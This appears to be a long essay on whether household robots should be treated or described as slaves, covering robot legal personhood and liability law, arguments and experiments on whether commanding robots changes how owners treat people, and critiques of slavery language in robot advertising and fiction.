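The European Parliament considered a more radical idea in a resolution it adopted in February 2017, based on a committee's 2016 draft report on robots and civil law. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), the resolution urged the European Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

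When a Roman slave with a fund failed to pay, the creditor sued the master. If a robot were an electronic person, and so a legal person in its own right, the robot itself could be the defendant, and its owner might no longer be liable for it.

The Parliament also discussed compulsory insurance, compensation funds and registration numbers like those on cars. *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?* points out that none of these measures requires robots to be electronic persons. For example, an insurer can compensate a cyclist injured by a robot without anyone deciding the robot's legal status.

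Chesterman groups the resolution with Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia and calls such gestures publicity stunts. That is unfair to the Parliament, which was trying to work out how victims would get paid. But the Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Who bears the loss

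Joanna Bryson, who had already argued that people must remain responsible for their robots, opposed the idea of electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), written with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They warned that companies could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Chesterman cites them when he observes that a manufacturer could tell victims to collect damages from a vehicle that owned nothing.

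Supporters of electronic persons can answer that the law could require each robot to have money or insurance. This meets the objection only if the amount is large enough, because any loss above that limit falls on the victim unless somebody else has to pay it. A low limit would also give owners less reason to prevent expensive accidents. A delivery company liable for at most €10,000 would save no more on liability by preventing a €40,000 injury than by preventing a €10,000 one.

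The objection is weaker against a fund for contracts. The flour mill can look up the bakery's program in the register, see that it has €10,000 and refuse a larger order or ask for payment in advance. The cyclist cannot check the register before a robot comes round the corner. Katz says his article is about contracts, and he would probably lift the limit for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone. His proposal is therefore much easier to defend than a general limit on liability for robots.

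For accidents, Deibel suggests compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund, and compares this with the Roman rule that let a master hand over his slave. But she expects the insurance limit to depend on the robot's market value or the profit it brings. Either limit could leave an injured cyclist with far too little compensation, since a cheap robot can cause an expensive injury. Insurance would protect victims better if its limit reflected the harm a robot could do.

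### What modern law already does

Chesterman argues that the law can deal with robots without creating a new kind of legal person or borrowing one from Roman law. Programs already make contracts for people, and in the United States the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises those contracts without treating the programs as persons. The law treats a program as an extension of whoever uses it, so its mistakes bind the user much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. The bakery would therefore ordinarily owe the mill the full €16,000, although the two could agree on a different limit beforehand.

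A business can also limit what it could lose through a robot by setting up a company to own it. If the owners use the company to commit fraud, a court may hold them personally liable. Chesterman would allow such companies as long as their limits on liability were transparent. He would also have legislators require traceable code, human oversight and financial security for possible harm.

Katz's best reply is that his register would be simpler, because it would need no company accounts or rules for shareholders. That would save a business with thousands of trading programs a lot of paperwork, but a legislature could reasonably decide that the paperwork protects creditors.

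Heine and Quintavalla doubt that simple extensions of present law will be enough. They worry about accidents for which no human is clearly at fault, and about operators who escape liability because they maintained a machine properly. In 2023 they also noted that it was unclear whether European product liability law covered software, a question the European Union has since settled.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. They can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale because of an update, or because the robot learned something dangerous while the manufacturer still controlled it. If the robot's complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one in some circumstances.

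As of October 2026 the directive does not yet apply to new robots. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that manufacturers place on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. The new directive removes this option.

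Under the new rules, a cyclist injured by a defective robot could claim the whole €40,000 from its manufacturer, whatever the robot was worth. If the robot was not defective, the cyclist would have to rely on national law, for example by showing that the owner had used it carelessly. National rules still differ, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. The directive would not cover the flour mill's loss, which is purely financial.

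Britain has gone further for self-driving cars. Deibel notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 introduced a single insurance policy covering both the driver and the vehicle, so an injured person can claim without first working out which was in control. Such a policy protects the victim in much the same way as a registered fund would, but it does not depend on how much money the owner has set aside for the car.

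In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter for the states. Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI, which rules out electronic persons there. Their laws would not obviously prevent a legislature from requiring a registered fund, since the robot's owner would remain the defendant. In California, since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were not at fault or that the system did not cause the harm.

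These laws leave gaps, particularly where a robot is neither defective nor carelessly used. Insurance and clearer rules about who must pay could fill many of them. Nobody has yet shown that filling the rest requires a legal status between person and thing.

### Borrowing a rule from slavery

David Gunkel thinks slavery appeals to lawyers as a model because they divide the world into persons and things, and robots seem to fit neither group. Roman law treated slaves partly as things and partly as persons, so it appears to offer a category for robots. Gunkel calls proposals to revive this category "Slavery 2.0" and argues that they create worse problems than the one they are supposed to solve.

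One of those problems concerns other cultures. Gunkel argues that the concept of slavery serves a particular cultural norm, and that extending it to other societies "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism" (quoted in Smith's 2023 review of his book *Person, Thing, Robot*). Jamaica, for example, where most people descend from enslaved Africans, would have good reason to reject an international treaty that gave robots the legal status of slaves.

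The lawyers who use Roman law reply that they are not defending slavery. Deibel calls it immoral and says her comparison is meant to show where modern legal ideas came from. Heine and Quintavalla say Roman law is no blueprint for AI, partly because slaves were actual persons who could think and feel. They are interested in how the Romans divided risks between an owner and the people who dealt with his slave.

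Modern law supports the reply that using a rule from Roman slave law does not mean endorsing slavery. According to Deibel, the rule that employers must pay for harm their workers do on the job comes partly from the Roman idea that masters should answer for those they profit from. A patient can rely on that rule to sue a hospital over a nurse's mistake without endorsing slavery. Some of the Roman rules also applied beyond slaves. Sons could have a *peculium*, free managers could bind the person who appointed them, and the owner of an animal that did damage could hand it over instead of paying.

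But some of the rules are harder to separate from slavery. *Book IV* records that fathers once handed over their children to people the children had wronged, and condemns the practice as inhuman, but it still allows masters to hand over slaves. It also denies a slave any claim for a wrong his master did him, even after he is freed. Neither rule would wrong a delivery robot that was not a moral patient. If a legislature applied them to a robot that was a person, an owner could settle his debts by handing over that person, and the robot would have no remedy for what the owner had done to it.

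Gunkel's objection is therefore stronger against making slavery a legal status for robots than against borrowing a single rule about money. The reply from those who borrow Roman rules also gives them a reason to drop the comparison when they draft laws. Chesterman remarks that long-discarded slave laws are not the strongest support for a new legal structure. A legislature could adopt Katz's register, along with the bank and the insurer, without mentioning slaves.

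## Whether commanding a robot harms its owner

Some critics think that a robot could harm its owner even if it only obeys. They fear that people who get used to ordering a humanlike machine about will start to treat other people the same way.

The argument could be sound even if a NEO has no thoughts or feelings, so people who are certain that robots cannot be slaves can still accept it.

A girl who grows up with a NEO might tell it from the age of four to fetch her shoes and pick up her toys, and it would do so whatever tone she used. At school, she might order a shy classmate about in the same tone. Her parents could blame the robot only if each step of the following explanation were true.

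| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The robot resembles a human | People respond to it as they would to a person, and differently from how they respond to a washing machine |
| Its owner gives orders and it never refuses | Records of how owners talk to it |
| The owner forms a habit | The same owners become more demanding over months of use |
| The habit carries over to people | People who command a robot treat others worse than similar people who do not |

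Whether commanding a robot changes how its owner treats people is the hardest part to establish, because people who are already bossy may enjoy owning robots. Researchers would need to randomly assign some people to command a robot and others not to, then compare how the two groups treat other people.

Some evidence suggests that people see AI systems as subordinates. *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment* cites earlier research in which users expected deference from artificial agents, much as they would from a human in a junior role. The evidence that people give them orders is stronger. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI. The tone was blunt in 81.5 per cent, meaning terse commands with nothing to soften them, and polite or deferential in only 6 per cent.

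But fewer than 1 per cent were rude. People also type terse commands into search engines, and few people worry that this will make them rude to others. Users may be blunt with an AI system because they do not think of it as a person, in which case the habit may not carry over to how they talk to people.

### Kant's dog

In the classic version of the argument, Immanuel Kant imagined a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work. Kant believed that people have no duties to animals, so he thought the man wrongs no one. But he also thought the man damages the kindly qualities he needs for his duties to other people. Several writers, including Mois Navon in *The Virtuous Servant Owner* (2021), apply this reasoning to robots that have no minds.

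Kant also objected to the wanton destruction of beautiful things in nature, even nonliving ones, because it weakens a feeling that helps prepare people for morality. He thought cruelty to animals was much worse because it dulls a person's sympathy for suffering. Kicking a robot does not require a person to ignore its pain, as kicking a dog does, because a robot feels none. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in 2018 that comparisons with animals are misleading for this sort of question.

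Navon answers that people become emotionally involved with robots much as they do with animals. This seems right of robots like the toy dinosaur Pleo, whose "torture" upset people who watched it on video. An owner might have to suppress real sympathy to hurt such a robot, even if the sympathy was mistaken. Telling a NEO to empty the dishwasher is different because it arouses no sympathy.

Scholars also disagree about what worried Kant. Some read him as predicting that a man who kicks dogs will go on to kick people. Others think he also objected to what the kick shows about the man's character. On the second reading, a man who spends his evenings humiliating a robot for fun has something wrong with him even if he is kind to everyone else, and no experiment on whether cruelty to robots carries over to people could refute this. Molinsky, who interviewed Joanna Bryson for his podcast *Imaginary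 Worlds*, reports that she would also ask why people want to treat robots badly. But this reading gives reason to object only to owners who enjoy being cruel, not to a tired parent who says "dishes" to a NEO and leaves the room.

### Whether slaveholders are good evidence

David Gunkel uses Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, to argue that slavery also harms masters. *The Virtuous Servant Owner* quotes Tocqueville's line "Servitude, which debases the slave, impoverishes the master", which is partly about money. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville compared the two banks of the Ohio River, which had much the same soil and climate. He found the free state of Ohio busy and prosperous, while white people in Kentucky associated work with slaves and avoided it.

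Earlier household machines such as the washing machine do not seem to have made their owners idle in this way, so robots may not either. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, cited in *Beyond the Command* (Wagman and Parks, 2021), estimated that the average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964, as people with washing machines washed far more clothes.

Tocqueville also described an effect on character closer to what critics of robots fear. He wrote that white Southerners learned from infancy to give orders and expect obedience, and that they grew up haughty, hasty and impatient with obstacles. He was describing their behaviour in general, including towards people they did not own.

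Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, expects something similar to happen with machines. When Molinsky said that robots are not human, Hampton replied that anyone who treats a thing like a slave will "develop certain symptoms", whether or not the thing is conscious. He relied on what slavery had done to slaveholders and gave no evidence from people who own machines.

Slaveholders are weaker evidence than Hampton suggests, because they dominated real people. Enslaved people ran away, worked slowly and learned to read in secret, and masters responded with whips, patrols and laws. Much of what masters learned from slavery was how to crush resistance. Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, wrote that it made white fathers "cruel and sensual" and their sons violent. In the households she described, men could legally rape the women they owned. These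 men were already being cruel to people, so their behavior is little evidence of whether cruelty to a machine would spread to people.

Navon makes a similar point about Sophia Auld, Frederick Douglass's mistress in Baltimore. Douglass remembered her as a kind woman who at first treated him as one human being ought to treat another, but became fierce as she learned to be a slaveholder. Navon thinks she was harmed by believing that she had to treat a slave as less than human, and that owning him would not have harmed her by itself. He adds that a machine programmed to obey would never give its owner a reason to impose her will on it.

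Douglass himself blamed "the fatal poison of irresponsible power", which supports Navon's argument less well, because a robot's owner has plenty of such power. But Auld used her power to stop Douglass from reading, and would even snatch a newspaper from him. It is hard to find anything in a NEO that its owner would need to suppress in this way.

Slave societies may still support a narrower fear, that commanding robots could make people impatient without making them cruel. The philosopher L. F. Miller, whom Navon quotes, argues that people should not treat the world as a place "in which your will is absolute". If Tocqueville's planters were impatient because hardly anyone had ever refused them, people who live with obedient robots could become impatient too. A researcher could test this by observing how robot owners react to being refused, for example when a waiter tells them that the kitchen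 has closed.

### Milgram's volunteers and the buyers of sex

Birhane and van Dijk deny that robots can be slaves, but they think treating robots as slaves could harm someone. They compare the robot to the actor in Milgram's experiments, and its owner to the volunteers who believed they were giving him electric shocks. One volunteer later searched the death notices in the local newspaper because he feared he had killed the man. Another shook so badly that he was not sure he could drive home.

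Birhane and van Dijk argue that these volunteers had done serious harm in the world as they experienced it. Similarly, people who think of their robots as slaves become slave owners in their own eyes. This does not harm the robot, so the only possible victims are the owner and perhaps society, if treating robots as slaves becomes common.

Milgram's volunteers were deceived, which weakens the comparison. They suffered because they thought the shocks were real, whereas someone who buys a NEO knows that it is a machine. Kant also feared that cruelty would harden people, but the volunteers' symptoms, such as nightmares about a stranger they might have killed, were nearly the opposite. Birhane and van Dijk's argument works best against owners who call their robots slaves and half believe it, and it does not apply to a household that gives its NEO orders all day but thinks of it as an appliance.

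Sex robots are a harder case because some of their makers want buyers to imagine a person. In *Sex Robot Matters* (*Technology and Society*, 2017), the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who directed the Campaign Against Sex Robots, argues that these machines copy the relationship between a man who buys sex and the person he buys it from. She says the buyer treats that person as an object, and quotes one buyer who compared paying for sex to using a public toilet and another who said it was like renting a girlfriend from a catalogue.

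David Levy, who writes in favour of sex robots, made the comparison before Richardson did. He argued that owners of the robots could expect about as much satisfaction as the clients of human prostitutes get. Richardson rejects the idea that it would be better for men who buy sex to use machines, arguing that if a practice is unethical between humans, people should not extend it to machines.

She considers the practice unethical because of what it does to women, so that reply needs more support. She tells the story of Brenda Myers-Powell, who was 14 when a man first paid her for sex. Myers-Powell cried throughout, and he carried on. No machine could suffer as she did, so the case against sex robots has to rest on what they do to their owners and, through their owners, to other people.

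Richardson cites evidence that men who buy sex are more likely to commit violent crimes against women. This does not show that buying sex makes men violent, because violent men may be more willing to buy it. The evidence also concerns sex bought from people, not the use of robots. To find out whether owning a sex robot makes men more violent, researchers would have to follow men from before they acquired one. Still, the argument that commanding a robot harms its owner's character applies better to a sex robot than to a NEO. The owner of a sex robot practises sex with something that looks like a woman and cannot refuse, and consent matters far more in sex than in housework.

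### What the experiments have found

Researchers have begun to test whether the way people treat machines affects how they treat other people, mostly using chatbots, voice assistants and simple computer programs. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls this effect "two-step" and describes the findings as limited and sometimes indirect. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes the effect on real-life interactions as unclear.

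*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* reports two preregistered experiments in which every participant worked with the same AI model for less than three minutes. The researchers told some participants that it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding and less warm. Afterwards, in an unrelated task, they judged someone they took to be another participant more harshly.

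This design is unusually good because the partner differed between the two groups only in its label. The result supports the idea that people can carry a demanding attitude from a machine to a human. But the participants were only giving an opinion, and a harsh judgement a few minutes later doesn't show that their character changed.

*How Human is AI?* (2026) comes closer to measuring conduct. Participants first worked with ChatGPT. Some blamed it for performing badly, while others encouraged it to feel proud. They then wrote an email to a subordinate who had admitted to skipping a required test before a product launch. The analysis covered about 150 people in four groups. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored 2.21 on average for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for emails from those who had praised it (p = 0.032).

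That is a sizeable difference, but the subordinate was imaginary, so no real person was affected. The comparison also doesn't show whether blaming ChatGPT made people harsher or praising it made them kinder. Participants blamed or praised ChatGPT rather than simply giving it orders, and a person can give a robot orders for years without blaming it.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports two large preregistered experiments in which people dealt first with a bot and later with other humans. Whether the person and the bot had cooperated affected how the person later treated humans. Dealing with a bot also reduced people's concern for others and their efforts to see another point of view, and the reduction persisted when they moved on to a human.

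These experiments are the best evidence that the carry-over affects conduct, but they provide little evidence about servants because they studied cooperation rather than obedience. An obedient robot does whatever its owner wants, and if the owner experiences this as cooperation, some of the effect might be good. The loss of concern for others is more worrying, because merely dealing with a bot caused it.

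Two researchers at Brigham Young University surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that digital assistants were making adults ruder to other humans, according to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019). Surveys of this kind can miss small or slow effects, and the assistants of 2019 could do much less than a NEO. But millions of people had been giving them orders for years by then, so a large effect should have been visible.

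Children might be more impressionable. Researchers at the University of Washington invited 22 families to a laboratory, where each child talked to an animated robot or cactus on a tablet, with a hidden researcher supplying its questions. The character taught the child to say "Bungo" to speed up its synthetic voice when it slowed down. GeekWire reports that 77 per cent of the children worked out that the word also worked on a second character. When their parents deliberately spoke slowly, 68 per cent said "Bungo" to them too.

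So children can carry a verbal habit from a machine to a parent within one visit. But the parents were in the room when the children learned the word, and many of the children may have treated it as a shared joke. GeekWire reassured readers in its headline that children know to talk differently to virtual assistants and to humans. "Bungo" is also harmless, and a child who says it to her mother has not learned to look down on her.

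None of these studies examined how people treated others after commanding a humanlike robot for weeks or months, so the last step of the argument is untested for household robots. The short experiments make some carry-over plausible, but they do not show that it lasts or that giving orders causes it.

Researchers could test this as 1X delivers its NEO robots. Because the first year's production has sold out, some customers will have a robot while others are still waiting. Both groups chose to order one, so comparing them would be fairer than comparing owners with people who never wanted a robot. Researchers could ask cleaners, delivery drivers and teachers how each family treats them, without telling them which families have a robot.

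### Changing the machine

Parents who do not want to wait for the results could choose a robot that neither looks nor sounds human. Bryson recommends this so that owners will not mistake the robot for a person. Wagman and Parks also want designers to move away from human forms, but for a different reason. They object to the command itself. When a user says "Alexa, tell me the weather!", a feminine voice does the kind of clerical work that employers used to give to women. A machine without a human voice would not teach users that women are there to take orders.

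A less humanlike robot would be worse at some jobs. The philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and two colleagues point out that a companion robot has to win the trust of a child, a disabled patient or an elderly person, and that a humanlike manner can help. Losing that manner could make a robot much less useful in a hospital, though it would matter little in a dishwasher.

Such a design might not prevent the carry-over either. In the experiments on harsh judgement, the people who became more demanding were those who knew they were dealing with AI. Making it more obvious that a robot is a machine could therefore make its owner less polite. Erik Sofge, a journalist who covers robotics, told Molinsky he was sure human drivers would cut in front of self-driving cars, because they would know the cars always give way. A car has no face, so its obedience to the rules would be what tempts these drivers.

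Designers can also build machines that encourage courtesy. In 2018 Amazon introduced a feature for children that has Alexa thank them for saying "please". Engineers have also tried a wake phrase that begins with "Excuse me", hoping that people will then make requests instead of giving commands. Such features are easy to add, and they might well help small children practise good manners.

Adults may find a robot that requires politeness irritating. Most users of AI are blunt when nobody asks them to be polite, and they would soon tire of a NEO that waited for "please" while a pan was burning. Courtesy also encourages people to think of the robot as a person, which Bryson wanted to avoid. And the robot still obeys, so a girl who says "please" and gets her shoes every time learns a good habit, but she doesn't learn that other people may say no.

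Wagman and Parks would change more than the wording. They want designers to create "social machines" with which people have a mutual relationship, and they imagine the machine as a potential equal. This would deal with the problem of unanswered command, but it would also require households to share power with a device they bought for chores such as laundry. If the device has no mind, it is hard to see what it would contribute to the relationship.

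### The virtuous servant owner

Navon accepts robots as servants but wants their owners to act virtuously, following a model he takes from the medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist Maimonides. Maimonides' *Laws of Slaves* allowed a master to work a "heathen slave" relentlessly but said that a virtuous master would not. He should give the slave some of every dish he eats, listen calmly to his complaints, and not shame him by word or deed or keep shouting at him. Part of Maimonides' reasoning concerned the master's own character and hope of divine mercy, so Navon thinks it can apply even when the servant has no mind.

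An owner who followed this advice would say "please" and "thank you" to a NEO and never hit it or shout at it, but would still regard it as property. Navon thinks good manners protect the owner's character, and regarding the robot as a slave stops the owner from mistaking it for a friend. Since decent people cannot bear to be slaveholders, he argues, the word "slave" will remind them that the robot is not a person.

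The second half of this plan depends on the word "slave" being repugnant, yet Navon then suggests saying "servant" instead, because "slave" causes too much offence. People have been fond of their servants for centuries, so the politer word would do much less to remind owners that the robot has no feelings. But if Navon keeps "slave", he has to persuade people to be courteous to something they call by a degrading name.

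Jordan Wales, a theologian, suggests that owners let themselves feel empathy for a robot and then redirect it to the real people whose behaviour shaped the robot's. Navon calls this utterly impractical, since few people think about the baker while eating a cookie. *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity* (2025) offers a little evidence for Wales's suggestion. In the study, a robot shared personal stories, either as its own or as those of other people. Participants' compassion for humanity changed more favourably when the robot credited real people (d = 0.48, a moderate difference).

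In that experiment the robot reminded its users, so they did not need the discipline that Navon doubts they have. But the study measured attitudes, and part of the difference may reflect a bad reaction to the robot that claimed the stories as its own. People who heard that robot felt less connected to others by the end of the study. A household robot also has fewer occasions to mention real people, and few owners would want it to say whose movements it had learned from every time it did a chore.

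Navon's remedy keeps the relation that critics reject, because the owner still buys the robot, commands it, can switch it off and decides how kindly to treat it. Maimonides's master had the same choice, because the law let him be harsh. Navon says that no ownership of human beings can be justified today, however virtuous the owner. If the robot is mindless, nobody suffers from the owner's power. But the argument about character concerns the owner's habits, and even a courteous owner can get used to having every wish granted. Such an owner might stop being polite to a waiter who refuses a request.

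Navon also draws on Kant, who thought the head of a household could possess servants by something like a property right, as long as he never behaved as if he owned them. In a footnote, Navon admits this arrangement seems closer to slavery than it first appears. Kant allowed the master to fetch back servants who left, and people poor enough to accept such a contract could probably never afford to leave.

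Navon proposes that manufacturers program robots to object when their owners abuse them, and to refuse to comply. This is the most promising part of his proposal, and he draws it from Maimonides's rule about complaints. He says a slave would cower, so an owner whose robot argues back is not in the position of a slaveholder. This goes too far, because enslaved people did argue and refuse, and they remained slaves. But a robot that refuses would at least give its owner some practice in being refused.

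A robot that refuses shouted orders would inconvenience its buyer, who has paid $20,000 for a machine that may not wash the dishes until he lowers his voice. Parents might pay extra for this feature in a robot that looks after children. But an owner who enjoys shouting at robots would buy a different model, so the people whose characters most worried Kant would be the least likely to own one that refuses.

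## Why critics reject the word, and what could replace it

Mois Navon suggested saying "servant" instead of "slave" because "slave" offends people. Joanna Bryson had already stopped using the word because readers took her to mean almost the opposite of what she meant.

On her blog, Bryson explains that she used to say "robots should be slaves" in talks to make clear that builders must not make robots that people would owe anything to. She assumed everyone agreed that no human can be a slave, so she thought calling robots slaves would obviously mean they were not human. She came to think that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line.

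She told Molinsky that she had first written about people's misplaced concern for robots in a paper called "Just an Artifact", which few people noticed. She tried again with another title, but that drew little notice either. "Robots Should Be Slaves", her third attempt, attracted attention, but many readers thought she was saying that robots could be like humans and that people should treat them badly anyway. She suspects that some of her critics read only the title.

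Bryson gave up the word "slave" but kept her design rule, which she could state in full without mentioning slaves. In March 2016 she argued on Twitter with a man who thought it would be demeaning to call a sentient robot a "slave" or even a "robot". She agreed that nobody should own a being with moral claims, and she answered him with the design rule.

### Machines advertised as slaves

Americans were calling machines slaves long before Bryson did. *The American Robot* (Abnet, 2020) reports that advocates of industry had described machines since the nineteenth century as new slaves that would help the country fulfil its democratic promise.

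In 1930 the Westinghouse Electric Company made the racial meaning explicit. Its engineer Phillips Thomas and a colleague moulded a rubber robot as a caricature of a Black man, dressed it in overalls and named it Rastus, after a character from the minstrel shows in which white performers blackened their faces to mock Black people. Thomas usually had the robot bow, sweep the floor and switch lights on and off. On stage in Chicago, he fired a beam of light at it, and an apple fell off its head. The next day's *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that Thomas "Tells of New Slaves".

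The newspaper meant electrons, which it praised for being identical and dependable. But electrons don't explain why Rastus had a black face, and the five other robots Westinghouse built between 1927 and 1939 drew crowds without one. The company chose a Black figure for Rastus because its white audiences already associated such figures with obedience.

Other writers used "slave" more as a measure of work. Ptak (2018) describes a 1932 *Popular Mechanics* article, "Machines–Masters or Slaves?", in which the engineer W. E. Wickenden estimated that replacing all machines with human muscle would take at least five billion slaves, at a time when the world had about two billion people. In February 1950, the magazine article *Here Come the Robots!* predicted "humanoid slaves" within 25 years.

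The best-known example appeared in 1957 in *Mechanix Illustrated*, a hobbyist magazine. The science fiction writer O. O. Binder told readers that by 1965 "We'll all have personal slaves again", who would dress them, comb their hair and serve their meals. He told readers not to be alarmed, because he meant robots.

In *Race after Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) points out that this "we" does not include the descendants of the people Lincoln freed. Binder's "again" supports her, because a Black reader whose great-grandparents had been slaves would not remember slavery as a convenience the family had lost. Most white families in the South had never owned slaves either, so Binder was inviting his readers to see themselves as heirs to a rich minority.

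### Slave narratives about robots

Gregory Hampton, the literature professor who worries about what commanding robots does to people, finds the same history in fiction. He told Molinsky that American robot stories tend to follow the stages of a slave narrative. They introduce the robot, describe its suffering and present the family that brought it into the house. Then the robot becomes enlightened, wants to be free, and plans to escape or to destroy its master.

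Hampton's main example is *Bicentennial Man*, a film in which Robin Williams plays a household robot called Andrew. The father of the family that owns Andrew tells his daughters that the robot is property but that they must treat him as if he were a person. Hampton says slaveholding households also blurred the line between property and person, because masters denied that their slaves were human while depending on their humanity. Andrew later buys his freedom, replaces his mechanical parts with organs and asks a court to recognise him as human. Hampton compares this part of the film to the civil rights era and asks what African Americans would not do to be included.

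The parallel shows where storytellers got their plots. It also helps explain why people who hear "robot slave" might expect an uprising, but it is not evidence that a manufactured machine will want to be free.

Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora argue more broadly in *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) that engineers and companies imagine robots as stand-ins for the enslaved, indentured and colonised people who used to do society's degraded work. In their account, the customer can feel free because something else does that work, and the people who still do much of it go unnoticed. Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights* credits David Gunkel with drawing attention to a similar connection between the design of robots and the treatment of racialised workers as machines.

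A new vocabulary alone would not satisfy these writers. A company could call its robots "assistants" and still advertise the pleasure of having someone to order about. Benjamin describes roboticists at MIT who carefully avoided calling their machines "servants" or "workers", or giving them skin that suggested a race. According to Wagman and Parks, she compares such raceless robots to "colour-blind" racism, in which people avoid mentioning race but do nothing about its effects.

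Atanasoski and Vora criticise a whole way of imagining machines, and their criticism is hard to test. The objections to the word "slave" itself are more specific. Critics say it misdescribes machines, makes them seem human, demeans the people who were slaves, and distracts from the people who work behind the machines.

### A false description

Birhane and van Dijk hold that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to be a slave, which is convincing for a NEO. They also think the comparison works in only one direction. People judge whether someone has dehumanised a worker by asking whether he used the worker as a machine, so it is informative to say that Edward Covey treated Frederick Douglass like a machine. Saying that a household treats its NEO like a slave compares a machine with a person who was treated as a machine, which leaves out what was wrong with slavery.

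But people often use literally false descriptions without misleading anyone. They call a computer's pointing device a "mouse", and mechanics call one part of a hydraulic clutch the "slave cylinder". So calling a machine a "slave" is not wrong just because it is literally false. The word does damage only if it gives people false beliefs.

Calling a humanlike robot a slave probably reinforces people's tendency to believe that it minds being mistreated. The engineering company Boston Dynamics released a video in which an employee poked a humanoid robot with a stick while it was trying to lift boxes. The video spread widely because the robot looked like a tormented worker, and many people joked about robots taking revenge. Even Bryson felt uneasy, although she knew she had no reason to.

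### Making a machine seem human

Birhane and van Dijk argue that calling a robot a slave already treats it as human. If they are right, the word undermines Bryson's original purpose. Navon, by contrast, expects the word to remind owners that the robot is not a person.

An experiment could settle this, but nobody seems to have tested how the word "slave" changes people's attitudes to a robot. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) comes closest. Its 1,270 participants had different views of robot rights depending on how the researchers introduced the subject. They became more favourable after reading, for example, about non-human entities that already have rights, such as companies. But they were responding to new information, and a single word may have much less effect.

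*Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) describes a study that tested whether changing a metaphor changes people's opinions. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 people a description of a city with rising crime. Among those whose description called crime a virus infecting the city, 44 per cent recommended social reforms over tougher enforcement, compared with 26 per cent of those whose description called it a wild beast. Other researchers later failed to find the effect in their own experiments, so the word "slave" may not have a large effect on how people see a robot.

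Researchers already have some of the questions they would need to test how the word "slave" affects people's views of robots. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) reports a survey in which people rated statements such as "It should always be morally acceptable to trade robots like possessions", but the survey did not vary what the robots were called. A researcher could show three groups the same video of a NEO folding laundry, with the narrator calling it a slave, a servant or a tool depending on the group, and then ask whether the robot would mind being sold. If the people who heard "slave" were more likely to say yes, Birhane and van Dijk would be right and Navon wrong.

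Until somebody does this, the slave cylinder suggests that calling an object a slave is not enough to make it seem human. Unlike a cylinder, which has no face and cannot speak, a NEO has a head and hands and does a servant's work, so the word would reinforce an impression that its shape already gives.

### In the same list as enslaved people

Some supporters of robot rights describe moral progress as a series of groups gaining recognition. Birhane and van Dijk quote the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who wrote that "We have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals" and asked whether robots might be next. They reply that listing enslaved people and women with robots lowers the status of the people without raising that of the robots.

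Critics also object to Coeckelbergh's "we", which, like Binder's, seems to refer to white men. Saying that "we" emancipated the slaves leaves out what enslaved people did for themselves. Frederick Douglass escaped, and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army. A robot given rights because philosophers argued on its behalf would have done nothing comparable.

Animal-rights campaigners have had a similar dispute. In 2005 PETA toured an exhibition that set photographs of enslaved people beside photographs of livestock, and many Black Americans were outraged. But the novelist Alice Walker, who is Black, had written an approving preface to a book comparing the treatment of animals with slavery. Walker could accept the comparison because animals suffer, but as far as anyone knows, a NEO does not. Comparing it with an enslaved person therefore likens a real atrocity to treatment that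 causes no suffering.

The objection does not apply to every sentence that mentions both slaves and robots. Someone who says "slaveholders denied the evidence in front of them, and robot owners might one day do the same" is comparing slaveholders with robot owners, without likening enslaved people to robots. Coeckelbergh may have meant only this. But he wrote about the people who gained recognition rather than those who had refused to grant it, and a reader could reasonably find that insulting.

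### The people behind the machine

In August 2026, Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, began hiring out cleaning robots for $30 an hour in a trial open to 1,000 homes. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* reports that the robots wear company uniforms and have names such as Chelsea and Elon, and warns that "not all humanoids are as independent as they look".

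When a 1X employee is steering NEO, for example, the owner's order to scrub the bath reaches a human being. If the owner shouts at the robot and calls it a slave, the employee may well hear. She is not a slave, since she presumably earns a wage and can resign, but the owner is applying the word to her work.

Even when nobody is steering a robot, less visible workers are involved. Birhane and van Dijk describe people who label images and sort lists for very low pay so that developers can train AI systems. Others do such work unpaid. Google's reCAPTCHA, which began as a way to keep out spam, later used the answers people typed to digitise old books and train image recognition. Birhane and van Dijk also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more advanced an automated system is, the more the human contribution matters.

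Robots can harm bystanders too. In October 2019 a Starship Technologies delivery robot blocked the ramp that Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, needed to get off the road. Birhane and van Dijk say that debating whether the robot had a right to be there would be like protecting the gun instead of the victim.

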